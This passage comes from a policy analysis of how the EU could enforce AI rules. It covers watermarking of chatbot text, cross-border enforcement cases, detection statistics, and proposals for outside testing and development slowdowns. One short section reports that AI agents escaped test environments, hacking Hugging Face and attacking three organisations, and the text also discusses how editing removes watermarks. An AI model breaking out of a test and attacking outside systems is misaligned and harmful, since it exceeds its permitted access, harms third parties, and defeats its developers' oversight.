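The EU fines total €95.7 million, and none of the authorities is publicly known to have collected its fine. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who might face consequences if they travelled to Europe.

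In Britain, the dispute was about the regulator's legal power to impose the fine as well as the money. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, and the tribunal considered their work to be outside British data protection law. A higher tribunal reversed that decision two years later and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing over the regulator's power.

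Clearview did make concessions at home. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, it agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in its photographs 23 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $50 million.

European regulators had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden fined its own police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands not to use it. This approach could also work for an unmarked AI system sold to European businesses, but it wouldn't work for a free chatbot that students use at home.

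### DeepSeek's different responses

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. When Italy's data protection authority asked how the chatbot handled users' data, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app was already unavailable in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had downloaded it could still use it, and the website still worked.

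The outcome was different when another Italian regulator asked for something less demanding. The competition authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek offered to improve the warnings, and the authority made the offer binding and closed the case by early January 2026.

South Korea also got DeepSeek to change its practices. The company suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's suggestion. It appointed a local representative and admitted that it had given too little consideration to Korean law. The regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts without permission to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the app returned to the app stores on 28 April.

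Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop transferring users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. This obliged the two companies to assess the report, but not to remove the app.

DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that a foreign firm may be more willing to add a notice or change a setting than to give up data or accept a foreign regulator's authority. Adding a watermark is more like adding a notice, which gives slight reason to expect foreign firms to comply with the marking rule. But Chinese law already requires DeepSeek to label its output, so it may resist European marking less than a firm with no such duty at home.

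### 4chan's refusal to pay

4chan, an anonymous American message board, has resisted Britain's Online Safety Act more openly. In October 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined it £20,000 for ignoring requests for information and added £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for lacking age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan refused to pay. In August 2025 it and the forum Kiwi Farms had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the British demands violated Americans' right to free speech.

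Several small file-sharing services blocked British visitors after Ofcom began to investigate them, without Ofcom having to fine them. Blocking protects people in Britain from the service, so it may be a success for the regulator even if the company never changes its product. If an unmarked chatbot blocked users in the EU, they would need a VPN or another chatbot.

### Reaching a firm through other companies

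If a foreign firm ignores a regulator, the regulator can turn to companies the firm depends on. App stores are often the easiest to approach because Apple and Google have large European businesses to protect. They can quickly stop new downloads, as the Italian and Korean cases show. But this may leave two private companies deciding whether an app is legal, and people can still use a chatbot that works in a web browser.

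Payment companies can have more influence. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after the *New York Times* described videos of abuse on the site. Within days, Pornhub deleted all videos from unverified users, most of its collection. However, performers who had done nothing illegal lost income, and no court had ruled on the matter first. Cutting off payments is also a much weaker threat against a free service.

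Websites depend on hosting and security companies but can replace them. In September 2022 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped Kiwi Farms because of threats to people's lives. Kiwi Farms went offline temporarily, then returned with other suppliers. An AI company also needs powerful computers, so it may have more trouble finding a new host, unless its model is small or its own country supplies the computers.

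The strongest measure is to order internet providers to block the service. Brazil's Supreme Court did this to the social network X on 30 August 2024, after X had refused to suspend certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. The court also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk, and took part of the money to pay X's fines. The court restored access on 8 October, after X had appointed a representative, suspended the accounts and paid about 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million) in fines.

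More than 20 million Brazilians lost access to X for over five weeks, and the court threatened people who used a VPN to reach it with fines of 50,000 reais a day. Blocking can also cut off the wrong service. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system mistakenly blocked part of Google Drive, and many Italians couldn't download their files for several hours.

Under EU product law, a market surveillance authority can order restrictions on access to an online service only if the service poses a serious risk and nothing else would remove that risk. A missing watermark on a homework essay is unlikely to qualify, although an app that produces unmarked deepfakes before an election might. Blocking, the measure that worked best in Brazil, is therefore probably unavailable for most breaches of the marking rule.

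### Pressure from Washington

Most of the large AI companies that the EU can reach are American, so enforcement can become a trade dispute. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American companies. That September the Commission reportedly delayed a fine against Google for several days over trade concerns before imposing the full €2.95 billion.

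After the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral. A week later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners from entering the United States.

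Both fines went ahead despite this pressure. It may have led to smaller fines or kept the Commission from opening some cases, but this is hard to prove. Uuk reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised in autumn 2026 to keep enforcing the EU's rules despite American opposition to international AI regulation. A marking case might be less provocative than the case against X, because a hidden watermark doesn't restrict what anybody may say. But an American government that sees any European fine as an attack on its companies may not make that distinction.

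### The planned cases against Anthropic and OpenAI

The first large test of the AI Office's powers concerns agents rather than marks. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October 2026 the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether any victims were in the EU. Euronews reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

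On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act's exemption for research is an obstacle. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law applies at that stage.

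Anthropic and OpenAI have European offices and customers, so collecting a fine from them should be fairly easy. The uncertainty in their cases is about legal power, which is the least troublesome requirement for enforcing the marking rule. The two cases could still affect marking, because they will need the same office's staff and political capital. A supervisor with a few dozen specialists will understandably give agents that hack other companies priority over a chatbot with a weak watermark.

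### Do firms out of reach gain an advantage?

If authorities enforce the rule only against firms with European offices, a foreign firm that ignores it is in the same position as the uncovered rival in the earlier example, even though the law formally applies to it.

Age checks on pornography sites provide some evidence of how many people might move to foreign providers that ignore a mandate. David Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that in American states with laws requiring these checks, searches for the largest site, which obeyed the laws or withdrew, fell by 51 per cent. Searches for a large foreign competitor that didn't comply rose by 48 per cent, and searches for VPNs rose by 24 per cent. These figures measure searches rather than visits, but the shift was large. Watermarks should cause a much smaller shift, because an age check interrupts every visitor and may require an identity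 document, while most chatbot users would never notice a watermark.

As a foreign firm wins more European customers, it usually depends more on app stores, payment companies and advertisers that regulators can approach. A small web service for students who want to cheat can avoid most of them. So uneven enforcement probably helps small services that evade the mandate more than it helps any large competitor of ChatGPT. The main exception would be a popular free chatbot that is funded from outside Europe and doesn't need European revenue.

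Firms inside the EU will notice the difference in treatment. In its *AI Act update* (2026), Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, urged its members to check without delay whether their systems fall under Article 50. A Luxembourg start-up that follows this advice pays for a watermark and a detector, while a competitor abroad can wait to see whether a regulator contacts it.

If the competitor then grows, firms that comply may turn against the rule. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, introduced age checks in Britain in July 2025. From February 2026 it shut out British users who had not already verified their age, and complained that the law had driven people to sites that did not comply.

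## Whether a mark does its job once everyone applies it

If every company obeyed the marking rule, no chatbot would lose users to an unmarked competitor. But the teacher would still need marks that survive in students' essays and a way to check for them. The fourth premise is that a feature works once every company adopts it. For text, this depends first on how a watermark gets into a sentence.

### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

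Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google published in 2024. Instead of drawing one next word at random from the model's list of probabilities, it draws several and runs a knockout tournament between them:

1. The software combines a secret key with the few preceding words to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin flips, but the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same scores.
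2. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities. The same word can come up more than once.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. Chance decides a tie.
4. Each later round uses a new set of scores, and the last candidate left becomes the next word.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and" and the candidates are "grey" and "overcast". If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, the next word is "grey". The scores might be reversed after different words, so neither word is favored over many sentences. But the chosen words score 1 more often than they would by chance.

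The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recalculates each word's scores and averages them. Unmarked text averages about one half, so a clearly higher average suggests that the text is marked.

The method has a small drawback. Nemecek and colleagues note that repeated answers to the same question become more alike with one fixed key.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

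The simplest tournament has one round and two candidates. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both do. If both draws produce the same word, there is no contest, and that word scores 1 half the time. So if *d* is the chance that the two draws differ, the average score of a marked word is

1/2 + *d*/4.

The table compares two extreme kinds of text. The last column gives the length at which each kind would, on average, reach a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

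| At every step, the model is choosing between | *d* | Average score | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely words | 0.50 | 0.625 | About 90 |
| One word at 99% and another at 1% | 0.02 | 0.505 | About 55,000 |

Extra rounds strengthen the signal, but they can't create a choice where the model has none. Most prose lies between the two extremes.

Anthropic warns that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings that control word choice.

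### A test on two open-weight models

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues published a test of SynthID-Text on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it using the same random seed, and once without it using a different seed. The third answer showed how much two unwatermarked answers differ by chance.

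The watermark made no more difference to prose than the new seed did. Another language model compared unlabelled pairs of marked and unmarked answers and rated most pairs as ties. The marked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1 per cent on Gemma and 51.5 per cent on Llama.

The models also attempted 364 programming problems ten times each. Llama's programs were correct 60.7 per cent of the time with the watermark and 63.8 per cent without it. Gemma's were correct 61.8 per cent of the time with it and 61.4 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

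Detection was the weaker part:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked prose outscores unmarked prose, full length | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code, full length | 55% | 57% |

The first two rows use a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts. In the last two, random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the detector could barely recognise marked code. Most programs were short, and more than a quarter were identical with and without the watermark.

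The failure on code matters little for the marking rule, since the European Commission's July guidelines exclude source code. The result for prose is more worrying because the transparency code requires a watermark only in text longer than 200 tokens, and at that length the detector missed about six in ten marked passages.

These results are for the published method, tested in English on two fairly small models with a detector that takes a simple average. They don't measure any company's deployed system. Google's public software also includes a trained detector, which may do better than the simple average.

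OpenAI reports higher figures for its watermark, textGrain. At the same target rate of false alarms, it detected about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages, according to Rijo. But those passages were about psychology, where wording is flexible, and OpenAI says detection was "substantially lower" in subjects such as mathematics. The gap between 39 and 80 per cent could come from a better watermark, a better detector or easier material. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text in its own comparisons, but its announcement gave no figures.

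### What editing does to a watermark

Each word's score depends on the few words before it, so changing one word gives the detector wrong scores for that word and the next few. Scattered edits can therefore affect the scores of more words than they change.

Light editing usually leaves a watermark detectable, but it is unclear how much editing counts as light. Rijo reports that detection in OpenAI's tests fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words changed. A student who rewords a chatbot's essay to sound more like their own writing might change that much without thinking about the watermark.

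A full rewrite or a translation removes the mark because it replaces the marked choices with new ones. If another company's chatbot writes the new text, that text may carry a mark that the first company's detector can't find.

Even unedited text may be easier to check in some languages than in others. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations across 11 languages that found uneven detection. The EU has 24 official languages, but as of September, no company had published its detection rates by language.

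Better engineering may never make watermarks impossible to remove. A theoretical result from 2023 shows that someone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. The proof depends on assumptions about what that person can do, and it doesn't show that an ordinary user could easily remove a watermark.

Making a watermark harder to remove can also make forgery easier. If the mark survives small edits, someone could insert a "not" into a chatbot's medical advice, and a detector would still attribute the dangerous version to the company. Signed metadata prevents this kind of forgery because any change to the file breaks the signature, but the metadata is easy to remove.

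This conflict is one reason that no text method yet has all four of the qualities the AI Act requires. Souverain (2025) and Puccetti (2026) both reached that conclusion. Puccetti's study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, also covered metadata, private logs and style-based detection. Puccetti found that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately.

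The transparency code's combination of metadata and a watermark helps when one of them fails by accident. It is less useful against a forger, who can strip the metadata and then edit the watermarked text.

The law requires the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a company whose mark often fails may still comply fully. In that case, stricter enforcement would not help the teacher.

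### How files lose their metadata

Metadata often disappears even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Social networks shrink and convert uploaded pictures, and many discard the metadata in the process. They have a good reason to remove some of it, since a photograph's metadata can reveal where the photographer lives.

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms. The company that made the video had marked it with C2PA metadata, but the mark was of almost no use to viewers because only YouTube gave them any indication that the video was artificial.

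The marking rule doesn't fix this, because it applies to the companies that supply generators and not to the platforms that carry their output. California's 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act also covers large platforms. From January 2027, they must show users the provenance information they find and must not knowingly strip it, where technically feasible.

Editing a text document can also make its metadata and watermark contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues want a common specification for keeping them consistent or detecting the mismatch.

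### One duty, many detectors

A mandate can make every company mark its text without giving readers one place to check for the marks. Each company has its own key, so for now people have to try each company's detector in turn, as the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, points out.

Images are easier to check because many companies use the same metadata format, which any compatible tool can read. But a company's own checker may look only for content from its own products. OpenAI says its public checker isn't designed to detect content from other AI services.

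As calculated earlier, ten detectors together would wrongly flag about one honest student in 100, even if each flagged only one human-written text in 1,000. A cut-off that strict also misses more marked text. In the simplified scheme where 60 per cent of the words in marked text are favoured, lowering the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would cut the share of 200-token marked texts detected from about 70 per cent to about 40 per cent.

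Companies that signed the transparency code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. In early December 2026, no shared text detector was open to the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI still restricted access to their own. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools, according to *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026).

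Puccetti proposes a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A reader would submit a text to a public website. The site would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating company's detector. In a looser version, several independent organisations would offer the same service. Either version would save the teacher from visiting ten websites, but the false alarms would still add up unless the service adjusted the cut-offs. Either might also send a student's essay to ten companies.

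A watermark could also use two keys. The company would add the mark with a private key, and anyone could check it with a public key that can't be used to forge it. Researchers have designed such watermarks for text, but none of the large companies has announced one for its chatbot.

A shared detector would also need a shared test. Existing benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and false-alarm rates, so one company's score of 80 per cent may not be comparable with another's. Nemecek and colleagues found no agreed protocol and no organisation accredited to audit the companies' claims. Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules if it finds the transparency code inadequate, but in July it judged the code adequate.

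### What an imperfect mark is good for

The think tank Brookings reasonably treats AI detection tools as one of several tools for platforms and individuals. An imperfect mark is enough for some jobs. For example, an AI company that wants to keep machine-written pages out of its training data benefits from removing even half of them, and it loses very little if it also removes a few human-written pages by mistake.

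A platform looking for fake accounts can pool many posts from the same account to detect a mark that is too weak to find in a single post, as the inspector in the earlier example did with essays.

The teacher has a harder job, because a decision about a single essay can harm a student. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which chatbots wrote half the essays and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

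| Share of AI essays detected | Source of the detection rate | AI-written if a mark is found | AI-written if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | OpenAI's test, a quarter of the words changed | 94% | 46% |
| 39% | Nemecek and colleagues, 200 tokens | 98% | 38% |
| 80% | OpenAI's test, 200 tokens | 99% | 17% |
| 95% | OpenAI's test, 400 tokens | 99% | 5% |

A detected mark is strong evidence of AI use in every row, but it is weaker when few students use AI. If chatbots wrote only 5 per cent of the essays and the detector finds 39 per cent of those, students wrote about a third of the flagged essays themselves.

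A mark also shows only that a chatbot was involved, not that a student cheated. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the same kind of watermark as an essay Claude wrote from scratch.

### Mistaking unmarked text for human writing

The last column of the table shows why a missing mark can mislead. In the first row, an essay without a detected mark is almost as likely to have been written by a chatbot as it was before the teacher checked. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns that someone could replace just a few words of Claude's text with synonyms and still pass the watermark test.

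People may still take the absence of a warning as reassurance. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people news headlines, with warnings attached to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a comparison group did. The experiments didn't test how people react to watermark detectors, but they suggest that marking most AI content could make the unmarked remainder more convincing, including content from people who chose a tool that adds no mark so they could deceive others.

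The risk of misplaced trust grows as the mandate succeeds. A missing mark becomes better evidence that ordinary text was not AI-generated, and readers may then trust unmarked text even in the cases where they should trust it least.

The wording of a detector's results could help. The detector in Google's public software can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked". A more accurate result for the teacher would be that the detector found no mark from one particular company and that the text may still be AI-written. The risk would remain for readers who never use a detector. Like the parents who never set up a V-chip, they get no direct benefit from the technology.

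Pennycook and colleagues found that the unwanted effect disappeared when they also labelled some true headlines as verified, because people no longer assumed that an unlabelled headline had passed a check. Photographers can do something similar with cameras that sign their pictures, but a student who wants to prove they wrote an essay has to rely on notes, drafts or a record of edits.

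## Mandates for costlier safeguards such as testing and slower development

A company can watermark its text and still sell the same chatbot on the same day, but other safeguards interfere much more with its business. Outside experts may need weeks to test a model, and may then find a reason not to release it. A developer might also have to keep a new model from its own researchers for a while, so that they can't immediately use it to help build the next one. These measures address larger dangers than watermarking does, such as AI help with biological weapons and AI systems that people can no longer control.

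Since the safeguards cost more, a company that adopts them alone has more to lose. That strengthens the case for a mandate, but the higher cost also gives each company more reason to evade one.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Some developers' safety policies account for the possibility that competitors won't adopt the same safeguards. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what protection a dangerous model needs before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune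 (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have safeguards rated 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If A and B have this kind of clause and C releases a dangerous model, A and B can both drop to 4. They are still more careful than C, but C now determines how careful they have to be. If C later improves to 6, it can cite A and B's weaker safeguards and lower its own again.

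The condition about overall risk rests on the idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger one more model adds to what is already available. This works when one model can substitute for another. A terrorist who already gets help from C's model gains little from a second model that gives the same help. It doesn't work when each model is a separate source of danger. If each unsafe model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, five such models have a combined risk of

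1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The fifth model adds almost as much risk as the first.

"Marginal-risk" clauses also came up on 17 July 2026, when the EU's AI Office met companies that had signed its code for general-purpose models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the discussion. According to Uuk, the AI Office told the companies that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. The effect of this limit depends largely on what counts as exceptional, since unsafe releases by competitors may become routine.

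A law can set minimum safeguards that still apply when a firm invokes one of these clauses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the AI Act separately from the Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond the law. OpenAI could then relax its extra precautions but not its legal duties. If the law also bound C, the clause should be triggered less often.

### Who accepted the EU's general-purpose code

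The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, works like the transparency code but covers the AI Act's duties for model providers. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories of the code. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety chapter. Google signed despite its concern that the code and the AI Act could slow Europe's development of AI. By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

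Most of the large Western developers therefore accepted the safety chapter, but they already had a legal duty to manage the risks it covers. Meta's refusal shows that it disliked the code, but the company did not reject every safety commitment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and independent audits in September 2026.

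### Calls for binding rules from inside the industry

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the option would exist, but they didn't ask for an immediate one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

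In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they develop or sell, so a joint promise to slow down could be illegal even if every company would keep it. An agreement to watermark text would carry much less risk under competition law.

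On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements. The table compares these elements with Anthropic's voluntary steps, drawing on a summary by Michael Parekh (2026).

| Proposed legal duty | What Anthropic has done voluntarily |
|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Published risk reports |
| Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Agreed to an outside assessment, with no power to block |
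| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Started working with such evaluators |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve the next | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Don't train or deploy models past set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that other company heads spoke out at about the same time. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before passing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward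 without regulation. They agree that companies need common rules, but they have not necessarily agreed to Amodei's law.

### What a waiting period costs

During a waiting period, researchers can go on working with the old model. If the new model would make them *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
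|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | About 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

A company that ignored the rule would gain this time on its rivals with every new model. With two models a year, each doubling the speed of research, the company would gain 90 days a year. That is a large gain because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei notes in Parekh's account. The temptation to break the rule would grow as AI became better at AI research, which is when a pause would matter most.

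A doubling is probably too high for a single model today. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure reflects all the help Anthropic gets from AI, and one new model would usually add only part of it.

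### Too strict or too weak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. His main point was that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a year of outside tests cost €5 million, it would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company with €10 billion a year, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with €20 million.

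Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lowering the threshold would cover more products but also burden small developers.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had made a different objection in September, when he argued that AI companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down. He was right, as Anthropic's delays show. But a company that can slow down alone may still slow down much less than it would if its competitors had to do the same.

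In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the companies should police themselves. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models would delay development by at most 84 days, assuming research stopped completely during each wait. If researchers could work at half speed with the old model, the delay would be 42 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

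In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates also criticised this bill, which they considered weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Amodei's November outline is stricter on all three points. It includes licensed testers, a power to block models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. However, an outline is easier to make strict than a bill because it doesn't have to define what would justify blocking a model.

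### What a company's support reveals

Anthropic's position on waiting periods fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since it will wait 14 days on its own but wants a law requiring 60 to 90. It could also be in an assurance game, where it would wait longer if it trusted its rivals to do the same. In that case, having evaluators inside every company might create enough trust without a fine, although the companies might still need permission under competition law.

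The payoff tables are for identical firms, but AI companies differ greatly in size. A large firm would normally oppose a useless safety rule that cost every firm €5 million a year. But if the rule drove out small competitors whose customers were worth €10 million a year to the large firm, that firm would gain a net €5 million a year and support the rule. It might make the same public statements as a firm in a prisoner's dilemma. A market leader could also support a slowdown because it would make its lead easier to keep.

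Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than statements are. Anthropic's pause on releases presumably costs it sales, but its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the measures as a whole to hurt the company much. A company's private requests are also evidence, which is why the leaked bill matters. A company could reduce the suspicion of regulatory capture by backing terms that help its smaller rivals, such as publicly funded tests.

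Executives may also support a mandate for reasons other than profit. One who believes that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone has a reason to want a universal slowdown even if the company would earn less, and would support a mandate in any of the three payoff tables.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to customers' specifications have faced a similar problem for years. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus, so careful suppliers compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The public gets most of the benefit, while the supplier pays for the checks and the customer may have to wait longer.

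In 2009 two gene synthesis suppliers proposed a cheap standard that relied on software to check orders against a list. Critics objected to the lack of expert review. Later that year both suppliers helped to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen customers and orders and to have experts examine suspicious matches. The consortium has said that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. They have kept screening voluntarily while other suppliers avoided the cost. They may have done so because universities and drug companies like to buy from reputable firms.

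The cost of screening becomes harder to bear as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $10 an order, it adds 1 per cent to a $1,000 order but 10 per cent to a $100 order. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less, and it will appeal most to the few customers who want to hide what they are doing.

Even if every supplier screened its orders, the screening would still have to work. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of them, including members of the consortium, shipped the DNA.

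The United States tried to mandate screening through buyers. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to use only suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. Even a worldwide rule for suppliers would leave a gap like the one for open-weight models, because laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines, but must then stop users from disabling it.

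### What AI developers must do today

The EU's AI Act sets the most demanding binding rules. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own tests of these models and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). But the Act doesn't require companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and it mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research in California could largely stay outside the rules. The planned EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may clarify how far the rules reach.

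The US has no comparable federal law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress had not acted after the September appeals. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) found no agreement among lawmakers, although OpenAI strongly supported talks on a bipartisan Senate bill. Sacks told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that the fears were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

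The White House accord relies on promises. On 3 December, company leaders and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A public deadline makes a broken promise easier to notice, as it did with the carmakers' braking pledge. California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, though it doesn't require them to pass an outside test before release.

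Britain has mainly relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. The government promised in 2024 to pass laws on the most powerful models, but Burnham's proposed pact would need other governments to agree.

### How these safeguards differ from marking

| | Marking AI output | Screening DNA orders | Outside testing | Waiting before a new model helps build the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
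| Main cost to the firm | Software and some lost users | Checks on each order | Fees, delay and possibly a blocked release | Slower research |
| How an inspector can check | Generate content and test it | Place a disguised order | Examine the model and the tests | Monitor research inside the company |
| What one holdout can do | Supply unmarked content | Supply a dangerous sequence | Release a model that harms people in any country | Pull ahead, perhaps with a model it can't control |
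| Need for agreement between states | Limited, since a country can regulate what firms sell there | High, since DNA is easy to ship | High for the most dangerous models | Very high if foreign rivals are close behind |

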